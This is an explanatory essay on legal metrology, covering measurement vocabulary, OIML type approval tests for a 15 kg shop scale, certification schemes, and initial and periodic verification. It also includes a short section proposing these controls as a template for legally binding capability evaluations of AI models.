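# Legal Metrology as a Template for Testing AI Capabilities

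## What makes a measuring instrument legally usable?

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. Legal metrology applies legal requirements and enforcement to measurements and measuring instruments. It usually covers shop scales, fuel pumps, household meters for gas, water and electricity, police speed meters and breath alcohol testers. Its rules set which instruments people may use for which purposes, and officials check that people follow them.

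In an ordinary sale by weight, a customer puts apples on a shop scale, the scale shows 2.500 kg, and at €4 a kilogram the price is €10. Neither side tests the scale. The customer has no reference weight, and the shopkeeper has a motive to leave a favourable error alone. *National metrology systems* (2020), a guide for governments from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes a general imbalance in which sellers are responsible for the measurement and buyers mostly know little about how it works. Honest sellers need protection too, because a rival whose scale reads 2% high can undercut them by almost 2% without losing revenue.

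Both parties rely on work that other people did before the sale. Somebody examined the scale's design, somebody tested this particular scale against known weights and sealed it, and an inspector may come back at any time. These legal controls secure accuracy and are also meant to provide assurance that nobody has tampered with the result. *Legal Metrology*, a January 2025 explainer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that scientific metrology is concerned with accuracy and gives no explicit assurance against tampering.

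The sums at stake in one sale are small, but they add up. OIML values a 1% error in measuring the world's yearly natural gas consumption at billions of euros or dollars. In its medical example, a 10% error in measuring cholesterol would leave 13% of the population without treatment they should have and expose 20% to unnecessary treatment.

### The vocabulary of a single test

Suppose an inspector tests the shop scale with a weight of 2.500 kg. Six terms cover most of what happens.

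The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. If the apples weigh 2.500 kg and their bag weighs 20 g, the measurand is 2.500 kg, although the load on the scale is 2.520 kg. Because the measurand depends on what people intend to measure, *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* concludes that they must decide what that is before they measure it. A scale that works perfectly can still give the wrong answer if someone uses it to measure the wrong thing.

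The error of indication is the reading minus a reference value. If a scale shows 2.504 kg with a 2.500 kg reference weight on it, its error is +4 g.

The maximum permissible error is the largest difference from the reference value that the rules allow an instrument to show. If the limit at this load is 5 g in either direction, a scale that shows 2.504 kg passes and one that shows 2.506 kg fails. At €4 a kilogram, a passing scale can misprice the apples by up to 2 cents. American rules call these limits tolerances, but OIML's *International vocabulary of terms in legal metrology (VIML)* (2022) advises against using the word in this sense.

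Measurement uncertainty describes how far the true value might plausibly lie from a measured result. The inspector's figure of +4 g is itself an imperfect measurement. Laboratories combine all the sources of doubt into one standard uncertainty *u*, then multiply it by a coverage factor *k*, a number larger than one, to get an expanded uncertainty *U* = *ku*. The accreditation body IAS (2022) defines the resulting coverage interval as one that contains the true value with a stated probability. With *u* = 0.25 g and *k* = 2, the scale's error lies between 3.5 g and 4.5 g with a probability of about 95%, and the scale passes because the whole interval is below the 5 g limit. With *u* = 1 g, the interval runs from 2 g to 6 g and includes the limit. The test then doesn't show whether the scale complies, so the regulations need a decision rule, fixed in advance, for who bears the doubt.

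Traceability is an unbroken chain of calibrations from a reading to a recognised standard, with the uncertainty stated at each step. A calibration establishes how an instrument's readings, or a weight's marked value, relate to a standard of known value. Suppose the national laboratory knows its standard to 0.1 mg, a calibration laboratory adds 1 mg of uncertainty when it compares its own weight with that standard, and calibrating the inspector's weight against the laboratory's adds 10 mg. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the uncertainty of the inspector's weight is √(0.1² + 1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05 mg, nearly all of it from the last step. This is about one five-hundredth of the 5 g limit, so an inspector in a shop can treat the weight as exact.

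A measured value is a number together with a reference, and the reference need not be a unit. The third edition of the VIM, the general vocabulary of metrology that OIML publishes with other international bodies, gives three kinds of reference. A mass of 0.152 kg refers to a unit. A hardness of 43.5 HRC refers to a procedure, the Rockwell C test, and has no meaning without it. A hormone concentration of 5.0 international units per litre in blood plasma refers to a particular reference material.

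ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft fourth edition, was open for voting from April 21 to July 14, 2026. It adds a chapter on nominal properties, which have no order (blood group is one), and uses a separate term, "examination", for determining them. The draft still treats properties that people can rank but not subtract or divide as quantities, and determining them as measurement.

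### The OIML and its publications

Governments founded the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, from its French initials) through a 1955 convention. It aims to align national rules on measuring instruments so that manufacturers do not face different requirements in each country. A conference of member states makes the highest-level decisions, a committee with one official from each member state does the regular work, and a bureau in Paris serves as secretariat. Project groups under eighteen technical committees write the technical texts.

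Those texts come in several kinds, each with its own letter. A Recommendation (R) is a model regulation that sets requirements and test methods for one kind of instrument. Documents (D) and Guides (G) advise authorities without setting requirements for an instrument. Basic Publications (B) contain the organisation's own operating rules, and Vocabularies (V) define its terms. Expert Reports (E) give only the views of their writers. *National metrology systems* is a Document (D 1:2020) that the OIML wrote with the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which looks after the kilogram and the other international units.

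Only the Recommendations are meant to become law, and they have no legal force until a national legislature or ministry adopts them. Member states undertake to implement them "to the greatest possible extent", which leaves considerable discretion. Trade law adds pressure to adopt them, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires countries to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because of the climate. The OIML counts as a standard-setting body under the agreement.

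OIML recommends that the national law be short and general. Error limits, test methods and inspection intervals go into decrees or other regulations, because amending a principal law is too slow and difficult to keep up with changes in instruments.

### Who does what

Four kinds of organisation stand behind the reading on the counter, and each answers for something different.

The national metrology institute keeps the country's measurement standards and passes the units on to laboratories below it. It compares its standards with those of other countries, and those comparisons are the reason to trust its kilogram. A conformity assessment body is an organisation authorised to test, inspect or certify products, such as scales, against legal requirements. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. The VIML's definition of a conformity assessment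 body explicitly excludes accreditation to keep the two tasks separate. The enforcement authority's inspectors use the powers of the state to enter shops, reject scales, order repairs, and take offenders to court or refer them to prosecutors.

Accreditation is generally voluntary, but regulations can make it compulsory. OIML strongly recommends it for testing bodies that do legal metrology work outside a national institute.

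In practice, many national institutes also do some of the legal work, such as studying new regulations or examining new designs. OIML's 2020 document warns that an institute which earns fees from a compulsory service may become reluctant to end it, even when the service is no longer technically necessary.

In the United States, NIST publishes Handbook 44, the main set of technical requirements for commercial instruments, but cannot impose it. Regulators, manufacturers and others develop the text through the National Council on Weights and Measures, which also runs the national programme for evaluating new designs. Each state decides whether to adopt the handbook, whose standards NIST calls "nonbinding and thus powerless" without a state law, and state officials test the scales.

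### Four stages of control

OIML's *Legal qualification of measuring instruments* (1979) defines a legal measuring instrument as one that meets all the prescribed legal requirements, which it divides into metrological, technical and administrative. Metrological requirements set the error limits and the conditions under which they apply. Technical requirements concern construction, which must keep the instrument accurate in use, give a clear result and offer few opportunities for fraud. Administrative requirements cover identification, examination and the granting or withdrawal of legal status. A perfectly accurate scale without its verification mark fails only the administrative requirements, but it still cannot legally be used to price goods.

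Section 6.5.3 of D 1:2020 recommends that regulations provide for checks on these requirements at four stages of an instrument's life: design, manufacture, service and correct use. The checks at each stage cover a kind of failure that the others are likely to miss.

**Design.** Before a new model of instrument goes on sale, experts test one or more specimens in a laboratory, and an authority decides whether to approve the type. A scale, for example, must stay within its error limits throughout its rated operating conditions, which are the specified ranges of temperature, voltage, load and other influences. Only a laboratory can easily vary conditions such as temperature and radio interference to check this. A scale that reads 8 g too high at 5 °C would pass an inspector's test in a warm shop, then overcharge every customer at a winter market.

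Some US states skip this stage, so the first official to look at a scale is the one who tests it when it enters service. NIST reports that these inspectors lack the tools, time and specialist knowledge for some of the necessary examinations, and that checking the security of every function can be impossible in the field. This was less of a problem with mechanical scales. In an electronic scale, a sensor under the pan produces a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, and stored settings turn the number into kilograms. The software may then subtract the weight of a container and calculate the price. Someone could tamper with any of these steps. The OIML has seen a general move from relying on verification alone towards approving the design.

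A scale can have a manufacturing error even if its design has been approved. In NIST's example of a stored setting, a sensor voltage of 1.75 mV stands for 2.50 kg. If the factory sets one scale to show 2.55 kg at that voltage, a €10 sale becomes €10.20, and the type approval would not reveal the error. The remedy is initial verification, the check of an individual instrument before its first legal use.

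An instrument that passes verification can become inaccurate in service. India's National Physical Laboratory defines instrumental drift as a change in readings over time caused by changes in the instrument's own properties. A scale that left verification with no error and drifted by 1 g a month would exceed a 5 g error limit in its sixth month, while still carrying its original verification mark. Owners may also readjust a scale on purpose. Seals, which are physical or software protections that prevent changes or make them evident, address deliberate adjustment but not wear, so scales also need later verifications and inspections. A scale that no longer complies should carry a rejection mark or lose its verification mark, and the owner must repair it or stop using it.

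**Correct use.** The last failure can occur even when the scale is accurate. A shopkeeper who never subtracts the 20 g bag charges 8 cents too much on every sale at €4 a kilogram, and a test with a reference weight would not reveal the error. OIML's guidance therefore also covers how people install and operate an instrument, including the surroundings they use it in, and makes the owner responsible for keeping it in conformity.

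The early stages also reduce the work needed in the later ones. The OIML noted in its 1979 document that findings from the examination of a design often let inspectors skip delicate tests that need special equipment. An inspector who knows that experts have examined the design can compare the scale with its certificate, look at the seals, and spend the rest of the visit checking the scale's accuracy and how it is used. This depends on the scale in the shop matching the one in the laboratory in every respect that affects its readings.

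### Capability evaluations of AI models

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do, such as a set of tasks with scored answers. The model is the trained network itself, a large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. The system is the model together with what people build around it, including standing instructions, tools for searching the web or running code, filters, and a limit on computing time. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks in one attempt might solve 60 if the testers let it run code and try ten times, so the score describes the model and the test set-up together, just as 43.5 HRC depends on both the steel and the Rockwell procedure. A law might depend on such a score because legislators want to base a duty on something they cannot observe directly, for example a model's ability to help an amateur break into a power company's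 network. Neither the model's size nor its developer's description is enough to establish that ability. A legislature could therefore set a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which a developer must take some action, such as tightening security before release. The score would then have legal consequences, as 2.500 kg does on the shop counter. The developer knows far more about the model than the regulator does and, like the shopkeeper, would have a motive to leave a favourable error alone.

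## How is a new type of instrument approved?

Suppose a manufacturer has designed an electronic shop scale that weighs up to 15 kg and shows weights in steps of 5 g. Many countries do not let shops use such a scale for trade until an authority has approved its design based on laboratory tests, a step called type approval. The manufacturer normally submits one scale with drawings, circuit plans, software documents and a picture showing where the seals and marks will go.

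The requirements come from OIML's *Non-automatic weighing instruments* (2006), or R 76. A scale is non-automatic if a person takes part in each weighing, for instance by putting the load on the pan and accepting the result. Countries adopt the text with or without changes. Australia's National Measurement Institute, NMI (2015), adopted it with changes.

The 2006 edition is still current, and work on its replacement is moving slowly. NCWM is the American body through which regulators and manufacturers develop NIST's Handbook 44, and its *2025 Weighing and Belt Conveyor Sector Meeting Report* (2025) states that the latest draft of the replacement drew 56 pages of comments and that the publication date was unclear. Delak (2026), in *International Legal Metrology Update*, dated the last activity to November 2025. The 2006 text remains usable partly because its technical requirements concern how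 an instrument performs and leave the design open.

### Accuracy class and scale interval

Every error limit in R 76 is a multiple of the verification scale interval, *e*. On an ordinary shop scale, *e* equals the smallest step on the display, so here *e* = 5 g. The number of intervals, *n*, is the maximum capacity divided by *e*, so *n* = 15,000 g / 5 g = 3,000.

These two numbers determine which accuracy class a scale can belong to. The classes run from I (special accuracy) through II (high) and III (medium) to IIII (ordinary), and shop scales usually belong to class III. A class III scale with an *e* of 5 g or more must have between 500 and 10,000 intervals, so 3,000 is acceptable. The class also sets a minimum capacity of 20 *e*, here 100 g, because the relative error can become large below it. An error of 2.5 g is 0.1% of a 2.5 kg load but 10% of a 25 g load.

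For class III, the maximum permissible error is half an interval up to 500 intervals, one interval up to 2,000, and one and a half above that. The 15 kg scale therefore has these limits:

| Load | Load in intervals | Maximum permissible error | Share of the load at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 kg | 0 to 500 | ±2.5 g | 0.1% |
| Above 2.5 kg, up to 10 kg | 500 to 2,000 | ±5 g | 0.05% |
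| Above 10 kg, up to 15 kg | 2,000 to 3,000 | ±7.5 g | 0.05% |

These limits apply during type tests and at initial verification. In service they are twice as wide, so this scale may be wrong by up to 5 g at 2.5 kg.

The display moves only in steps of 5 g, which is too coarse to show whether an error is within the 2.5 g limit. Testers therefore find the point at which the display changes. In OIML's example, they put 1 kg on a scale with *e* = 5 g, and it shows 1,000 g. They add 0.5 g weights until the display changes to 1,005 g, which happens when they have added a total of 1.5 g. The display changes when the unrounded value passes 1,002.5 g, so the unrounded value for the 1 kg load alone was 1,002.5 − 1.5 = 1,001 g, and the error is +1 g. If the same method gives an error of +0.5 g with the pan almost empty, testers subtract that from the +1 g and record an error of +0.5 g.

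### The tests

The laboratory first examines the scale under normal conditions. To test accuracy over the range, testers apply at least ten different loads in rising order up to 15 kg and then remove them again. They do both because a load cell, the metal sensor that bends slightly under the pan, can give different readings as the load rises and as it falls. The loads must include the minimum and maximum capacity and values near the points where the error limit changes, which for this scale means about 100 g, 2.5 kg, 10 kg and 15 kg. The reference weights may be wrong by at most a third of the error limit, which is 0.83 g at 2.5 kg.

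To check repeatability, testers weigh loads of about 7.5 kg and nearly 15 kg ten times each. The highest and lowest results may differ by no more than 5 g for the lighter load and 7.5 g for the heavier one. Shoppers rarely put a bag in the middle of the pan, so testers also place 5 kg on each quarter of it in turn, and the ordinary 5 g limit applies in every position. They then leave nearly 15 kg on the scale for half an hour. The reading may drift by up to 2.5 g in that time, and by no more than 1 g in the second fifteen minutes. A scale that drifts more can still pass if its reading stays within 7.5 g of the starting value for four hours.

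The next tests cover the rated operating conditions. The scale must work from −10 °C to 40 °C unless the manufacturer marks other limits on it, and the range for a class III scale must span at least 30 °C. Testers repeat the weighing test at 20 °C, 40 °C, −10 °C, 5 °C and again at 20 °C, each time after the scale has spent two hours at a stable temperature. The error limits are the same as at room temperature. A scale that reads 8 g too high at 5 °C, like the one at the winter market in the previous section, would fail at every load, because even the widest limit is 7.5 g. The reading of the empty scale must not shift by more than 5 g for each 5 °C change in temperature.

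To test the effect of humidity, testers keep the scale at 40 °C and 85% relative humidity for two days, then weigh at least five loads on it. They make the same measurements at 20 °C and 50% humidity before and afterwards. To test the effect of the power supply, they lower the mains voltage to 85% of its nominal value and raise it to 110%, which is about 196 V and 253 V on a 230 V supply.

A load cell responds only to the part of the weight that acts along its own axis, so tilting a scale can lower its reading. If a scale has neither a bubble level nor a tilt sensor, testers tilt it by 50 mm per metre, or about 2.9°. At that angle, the reading from an uncorrected load cell is multiplied by cos 2.9° ≈ 0.99875, which at 15 kg is a loss of almost 19 g. The most the tilt is allowed to change the reading at that load is 7.5 g, so such a scale would fail. This is why shop scales have a bubble level.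 Testers tilt a scale with a bubble level only until the bubble touches the edge of its ring. For the 15 kg scale, the manufacturer would have to draw the ring so that the bubble touches it before the tilt reaches about 1.8°.

Electrical disturbances have a different pass criterion. Testers cut the mains power for between half a cycle and 250 cycles (five seconds at 50 Hz). They also send bursts of 1 kV spikes down the power line, apply static discharges of up to 6 kV by contact and 8 kV through the air, and expose the scale to radio fields of 10 V/m. With a small load on the pan, the reading may change by at most *e*, here 5 g. A larger change is acceptable only if the scale detects the fault and reacts to it, for example by switching off the display or sounding an alarm. A scale can therefore pass if it goes blank when somebody uses a radio beside it, but not if it shows 210 g for a 200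 g load without warning, since neither the shopkeeper nor the customer would notice the error.

The radio test also shows how a text can become outdated. The 2006 edition's frequency range ends at 2 GHz, below the 2.4 GHz band that Wi-Fi uses. OIML anticipated the general problem and advised laboratories to follow the newest international standards for electrical tests, even if the Recommendation cites an older edition.

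The span stability test checks whether an instrument's error changes over time. The laboratory weighs the same load of about 15 kg at least eight times over 28 days or the duration of the other tests, whichever is shorter. The error may vary by up to 3.75 g. If the results show a trend larger than half of this limit, testers must continue until the trend stops, reverses or exceeds the limit, so an instrument that drifts slowly cannot pass just because the test period ended.

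The endurance test comes last because it wears the scale out. A machine loads and unloads the pan 100,000 times with about 7.5 kg, and testers compare the scale's errors before and after. The change may not exceed the maximum permissible error. A scale used 300 times a day would reach 100,000 weighings in about eleven months, although most of its loads would be lighter. The test therefore gives some evidence about wear in the first year or so, but much less about wear in the tenth year.

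Throughout the programme, the laboratory varies one factor at a time and keeps the others close to normal. This makes it easy to tell what caused an error, but it leaves combinations untested. Suppose that at 15 kg, where the limit is 7.5 g, cold makes a scale read 6 g low and a slight tilt makes it read another 6 g low. The scale would pass both tests but read 12 g low when it was both cold and tilted. That error exceeds the test limit, though it is within the 15 g allowed in service.

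### From one specimen to thousands of scales

These tests show how one scale behaved at about ten loads and a few temperatures, but approval covers every scale of the type at every load in its range. Approval therefore relies on three separate inferences, some more secure than others.

The most secure inference is from the tested loads to the loads between them. Nobody tests the scale at 6.37 kg, but the metal in a load cell bends almost in proportion to the load, so the scale's error changes smoothly as the load increases. If the error is +1 g at 5 kg and +2 g at 7.5 kg, no ordinary mechanical cause would make it +20 g at 6.37 kg. Testers choose the loads where a smoothly changing error is most likely to exceed the permitted limits, which are the two ends of the range and the points where the limit changes. Software can behave much less smoothly, and R 76 provides for a separate examination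 of it.

The second inference runs from one model to its relatives. Manufacturers often submit a family of scales that share a design but differ in capacity, and R 76 contains a worked example that includes this very scale. The class III family has five models:

| Capacity | *e* | Intervals | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | 0.5 g | 3,000 | Yes |
| 3 kg | 1 g | 3,000 | No |
| 5 kg | 2 g | 2,500 | No |
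| 15 kg | 5 g | 3,000 | In part |
| 60 kg | 20 g | 3,000 | No |

The laboratory must test the model with the smallest interval and the model with the most intervals, because these are the hardest to get right. Here the 1.5 kg scale is both. Its approval cannot extend to the 60 kg model. This is because OIML accepts an untested model only if its capacity lies between those of two tested models no more than a factor of ten apart, or if it is no finer than a tested model and has at most about five times that model's capacity. If the laboratory also tests the 15 kg scale, the first rule covers the 3 kg and 5 kg models and the second covers the 60 kg model.

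The 15 kg scale goes through only the more important tests, such as accuracy, repeatability, temperature and off-centre loading. The laboratory normally need not repeat the tilt, humidity, disturbance and endurance tests it has already done on other members of the submission. The 15 kg model may therefore be approved for damp conditions without ever having been tested in them. This is reasonable as long as the models share the parts that humidity affects. Where they differ, for instance in their housing, the laboratory may have to do additional tests.

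Manufacturers can also submit parts separately, in which case R 76 divides the permissible error among them. A typical division gives the load cell 0.7 of the limit, the electronics 0.5 and the connecting elements 0.5. R 76 requires the squares of these fractions to add up to no more than 1, and 0.7² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.99. Between 2.5 kg and 10 kg, where the whole scale may be wrong by 5 g, the shares are 3.5 g, 2.5 g and 2.5 g. They add up to 8.5 g, but independent errors rarely all reach their limits in the same direction, as with the chain of calibrations in the previous section, so their combined size is about √(3.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.97 g. This calculation would underestimate the combined error if one cause, such as heat, pushed all three parts the same way.

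The type tests give the least support to the third inference, from the specimen to the factory's output. The manufacturer chooses which scale to submit and has an incentive to choose a good one. OIML (2025), in the rules of its certification system, requires specimens to represent production but acknowledges that the evaluation includes no formal check that they do. Later checks of each scale catch only some departures from the approved specimen. If the factory switched to a cheaper load cell that is accurate at 20 °C but inaccurate at −10 °C, every scale could still pass a test in a warm room. Production itself therefore also needs a control, and the European and American systems each have one.

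### What the certificate fixes

An OIML certificate attests that a type met the requirements when the laboratory tested it. For the family above, it can list the five models or state the limits a model must stay within: class III, a capacity of up to 60 kg, an interval of at least 0.5 g, no more than 3,000 intervals, and temperatures from −10 °C to 40 °C. The certificate and test report together identify the approved parts and software and show where the seals and marks belong. Most of the design documents are confidential, but the picture of the seals and marks is not.

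The stated limits let a manufacturer add some models without further tests. A 6 kg scale with *e* = 2 g has 3,000 intervals and lies between two tested capacities, so the certificate can cover it. A 15 kg scale with *e* = 2 g has 7,500 intervals and needs a new evaluation, even if the manufacturer changed only the display setting, because nobody has shown that the load cell is that accurate.

Other changes matter only if they could affect the measurement or its protection. A different pan, housing or temperature range may require a retest of whatever the change affects. A manufacturer can often replace a load cell with another that has its own OIML certificate, provided calculations show that it is compatible with the electronics. The assessment excludes functions unrelated to determining mass, as long as they do not interfere with the measurement. European law requires the manufacturer to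 tell the body that issued the certificate about any modification that may affect conformity, and such a modification needs an addition to the certificate. The manufacturer, who knows the design best and pays for any retest, is therefore the first to judge whether a change matters.

### Using another country's test results

The full programme takes weeks of laboratory time, and without cooperation between countries a manufacturer would have to repeat it for every national market. The OIML Certification System, which began on January 1, 2018, is meant to prevent this. A manufacturer from any country can apply to an issuing authority, a certification body approved by OIML's management committee. A test laboratory carries out the tests in the relevant Recommendation. The issuing authority evaluates the results and issues a certificate with a detailed report, which the manufacturer can submit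 to other countries.

An OIML certificate is not itself a type approval. National bodies that take part sign a declaration stating which kinds of instrument they cover and on what terms. They agree in principle to base their own approval on the foreign report, but may list additional national requirements. Participation is voluntary. OIML's *Info for manufacturers*, written for the launch of the system, says that a body which rejects a certificate from Scheme A, the advanced level, must justify the rejection in writing.

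A country that accepts such a report relies on a laboratory it does not supervise. In Scheme A, outside experts therefore assess the issuing authorities and laboratories, either for an accreditation body or as peers from other participating organisations. Admitting or suspending an authority or laboratory requires the support of at least 80% of the management committee's voting members. Scheme B is an entry level where a body can declare its own competence and supply evidence for it. A new category of instrument normally starts in Scheme B and moves to Scheme A after two years.

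OIML treats results from manufacturers' own laboratories with more caution. These laboratories can take part, but they must work under controlled supervision when they test their parent company's products. The report must disclose where the data came from, and each country decides whether to accept the data.

The system is established but far from universal. Schmidt (2026), in *OIML-CS report on 2025*, counted 14 issuing authorities and 38 participating bodies that accept their work, up from 12 and 33 in 2021. The issuing authorities produced 292 certificates in 2024. Schmidt considers the growth in accepting bodies too slow. A certificate is worth more to a manufacturer when more countries accept it. A working group is also exploring whether the system should check that manufactured products conform to the certified type, which it does not do now.

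### The European and American routes

Two European directives cover measuring instruments. NMi's *Non-Automatic Weighing Instruments* (2019) explains that most shop scales fall under Directive 2014/31/EU. The Measuring Instruments Directive, 2014/32/EU, covers utility meters, fuel pumps, taximeters and automatic weighing machines, among others. Both let manufacturers choose between combinations of standard procedures, known as modules. Notified bodies, such as the Dutch certification body NMi, carry out the assessments. These are conformity assessment bodies that a member state has authorised and reported to the European Commission.

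For the 15 kg scale, the manufacturer would normally begin with module B, type examination, in which a notified body examines the design and tests a specimen much as described above. Before selling any scales, the manufacturer must also complete a module that covers production, and the two main choices are modules F and D. Under module F, a notified body examines and tests every scale. Under module D, the manufacturer tests the scales, and a notified body approves and periodically audits the factory's quality system, including its procedures for production and final testing. Module F suits a small producer, while a factory that makes thousands of scales will usually find module D cheaper. A single custom-built weighbridge can go through module G, in which the notified body checks the design and the finished instrument together.

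The Measuring Instruments Directive offers a further option, module H1, for many instruments. The notified body examines the design from its documentation and approves a quality system that covers everything from design to final testing. The manufacturer can supply the supporting test results from its own laboratory, so H1 moves much of the testing from the notified body to the manufacturer and relies on audits to check the manufacturer's work. Whichever combination a manufacturer chooses, the resulting marks allow the instrument to be sold throughout the EU.

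The United States has no equivalent federal approval for shop scales. Laboratories authorised by the National Type Evaluation Program, which NCWM runs, test new designs against NIST Handbook 44, and the program issues a Certificate of Conformance to those that pass. The certificate has legal force where a state requires one. For a class III scale with 3,000 intervals, the handbook's limits for new equipment are also half an interval, one interval and one and a half intervals in the same load bands, so the 15 kg scale would again have to stay within 2.5 g, 5 g and 7.5 g. The two texts differ more in how often they change. NIST publishes a new edition of the handbook every year, and *Handbook 44* (2026) includes amendments from 2025, whereas the text of R 76 has not changed for two decades.

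The American programme also controls the production of equipment, such as load cells, whose behaviour in heat and cold a field inspector cannot test. To keep its certificate, the manufacturer must let an outside auditor check how the factory ensures that its products still match the approved type.

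## How is each instrument checked before and during use?

A scale can be outside the error limits even when its design has type approval and its factory has passed its audits. Each scale is therefore checked before its first legal use and again later. OIML's *Initial and subsequent verification of measuring instruments and processes* (1988), known as D 20, describes both kinds of check. It leaves the time and place of initial verification to national rules. Initial verification can happen in the factory, at the dealer's or in the shop, or partly in a laboratory and partly on site.

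### Initial verification

Suppose an inspector verifies the 15 kg scale from the previous section in the shop that bought it. The inspector first compares the scale with its type certificate to confirm that it matches the approved design. The inspector then checks the installation to make sure that the scale is level, that its power supply is suitable, and that customers can see the display.

The inspector then loads the pan with reference weights at the bottom, middle and top of the scale's range, and works out the unrounded error at each load. If the error at 2 kg is +1 g, the scale passes at that load because the limit is 2.5 g. The inspector may also check that the controls work and that the scale gives the same reading whether the load is rising or falling.

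Where a scale is tested can matter because its load cell responds to gravity, which weakens with height. In a shop 1,000 m above the factory, the scale reads about 2 to 3 g low for a 10 kg load, and the error limit at that load is 5 g. For this reason, OIML's *Principles of assurance of metrological control* (D 16, 2011) includes some scales among the instruments that need to be verified where they will be used.

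Testers check a new water meter by connecting it in line with a reference meter and running the same water through both. If the reference meter records 100 litres and the new one 101.5, the error is +1.5%. They repeat the test at several flow rates, because a meter that is accurate with the tap fully open may fail to register a slow trickle.

The first section left open who bears the risk of a wrong decision when a result lies close to the limit. Under the principle of shared risk in OIML D 16, regulations cap the uncertainty of the test in advance, and the inspector then treats the measured error as exact. A scale with a measured error of 2.4 g passes and one with 2.6 g fails, even though either decision could be wrong with an uncertainty of 0.5 g. If inspectors allowed for uncertainty case by case, the pass mark would vary with the conditions of each test, which would be hard to defend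 in a legal dispute.

When a scale passes, the inspector seals it and adds a mark showing who did the check. In France the mark is a grey sticker that has a handshake symbol and identifies the manufacturer or verification body, according to WELMEC, the association of European legal metrology authorities. Instruments sold under the European directives carry the CE mark, the letter M with the last two digits of the year, and the number of the notified body.

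A traditional seal is a wire threaded through the heads of two screws and closed with a crimped lead or plastic plug. A sticker that tears when somebody opens the housing does the same job. Anyone can break a seal in seconds, but it is hard to restore, so a broken seal shows the next inspector that somebody may have changed the adjustment. Seals protect only what should stay the same. OIML notes in D 20 that the part of a scale that stores the price per kilogram generally stays unsealed, because shopkeepers have to change their prices.

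### Verification by the manufacturer

A factory that makes thousands of scales a month would keep a team of inspectors busy repeating tests that its staff had just done. Many countries therefore let an approved manufacturer declare that its products meet the requirements for initial verification. Module D, described in the previous section, is the European version. The international model is OIML's *Initial verification of measuring instruments utilizing the manufacturer's quality management system* (D 27, 2001).

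The manufacturer applies to the national authority for authorisation, submitting its type approval certificate, the test report, a list of subcontractors and the full documentation of its quality system. The authority checks staff, test equipment and procedures before it authorises the manufacturer, and returns at set intervals. It must provide for unannounced inspections and have a procedure for withdrawing the authorisation. The manufacturer tests every instrument or a documented sample, and keeps records detailed enough for somebody else to repeat the tests. Each declaration is a label, mark or signed certificate.

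OIML also covers errors in the factory's own test equipment. Suppose a manufacturer discovers in June that one of its reference weights has been 2 g light since April. It must analyse the probable effect on every scale it declared compliant in those months and record what it did about the scales and the weight. It can do this only because its records link each scale or production lot to its tests.

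A manufacturer that verifies its own instruments has a conflict of interest, because it profits when they pass. D 20 accepts the arrangement if the manufacturer has a strong enough incentive to test properly and an outside party keeps control, for instance through spot checks or by investigating complaints. The penalties it lists include fines, stricter inspections and loss of the type approval. D 16 adds that a long sea voyage can undo an accurate factory adjustment, even if the manufacturer tested honestly. It suggests recognising the manufacturer's verification until market surveillance clearly shows unacceptable performance. The law could then require verification at the place of use, at the manufacturer's expense.

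### Why the limits are wider in service

Suppose the scale has an error of +4 g at 2 kg. At initial verification the limit is 2.5 g, so the scale fails and cannot enter service. If an inspector finds the same error a year later, the limit is 5 g and the scale passes. At €4 a kilogram, the error would overcharge a customer by 1.6 cents on an €8 purchase in either case.

The difference allows for normal wear. If 2.5 g were the limit throughout, a scale that passed with an error of 2.4 g would become illegal if it drifted by more than 0.1 g, and even a careful owner could hardly prevent that. D 16 calls a factor of two a rule of thumb and notes that some instruments have a factor of 1.5 or no extra allowance. France doubles the limits for scales but not for most meters for liquids other than water.

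Countries also differ on when the wider limit applies. Under D 16, it applies to inspections of instruments in use, while verification has its own, usually narrower limit. The 4 g scale could therefore pass an inspection one day and fail its periodic verification the next. In France, the doubled limit for scales applies to checks in service generally, which are mainly periodic verifications. OIML points out that if a country drops periodic verification and relies on inspections, the errors consumers meet in practice can grow to the wider limit.

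An owner could exploit the allowance by keeping every scale a little high. American rules prohibit this. NIST's *Witness Testing in Official Weights and Measures Inspections* quotes the provision in Handbook 44, under which equipment at one place of business is not properly maintained if its errors predominantly favour the user. If nine of a supermarket's ten scales read 4 g high, each might pass on its own, but the supermarket would still be breaking the rule.

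### Later checks and their timing

A subsequent verification is usually shorter than the first. The inspector mainly checks the overall error and anything that can change with time or use, such as the zero setting, and also looks at the seals and marks.

Inspectors can also test the whole measurement, including the person who makes it. D 20 suggests posing as a customer and letting the normal staff do the weighing. In chemical and clinical laboratories, one result depends on several instruments and materials, and checking each separately reveals little. D 20 therefore has the authority send the laboratory samples whose values it knows and compare the reported results with those values. In a double-blind test, the staff do not know that the sample is a test.

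The interval between verifications should depend on how fast an instrument deteriorates. OIML (2006) separates mechanical wear from the drift and ageing of electronic parts, and either can move the error towards the limit. Suppose data from shops show that the error of one type of scale rises by at most 1 g a year at 2 kg. A scale that barely passed verification at +2.5 g would take at least two and a half years to reach the 5 g in-service limit, so a two-year interval is safe. If the error rose by up to 2 g a year, the scale could reach the limit after fifteen months, and the interval would have to be about a year.

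The French intervals show how much instruments differ:

| Instrument | Interval |
|---|---|
| Fuel pumps and taximeters | 1 year |
| Scales under 30 kg for direct sales to the public | 2 years |
| Other scales in regulated use | 1 year |
| Trade weights | 4 years |
| Gas meters with a turbine or rotary mechanism | 5 years |
| Electricity meters | 10 years |
| Gas meters with a diaphragm | 20 years |

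Some instruments never need a second check. A glass measure with a line on it, for example, cannot change its volume without breaking, so initial verification is enough. For instruments that are verified periodically, a repair, a known shock or a complaint can make a new verification necessary before the interval is over.

Authorities seldom calculate the intervals between checks from long-term tests. According to D 16, they normally rely on past experience and advice from abroad, and nearly everyone involved except the repairers prefers longer intervals and may lobby for them. D 16 recommends checking new kinds of instrument often at first, then lengthening or shortening the interval as data come in. The useful figure for setting the interval is the instrument's error before anyone cleans or adjusts it. Authorities often lack this figure because repairers are not always required to test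 an instrument first and report the result.

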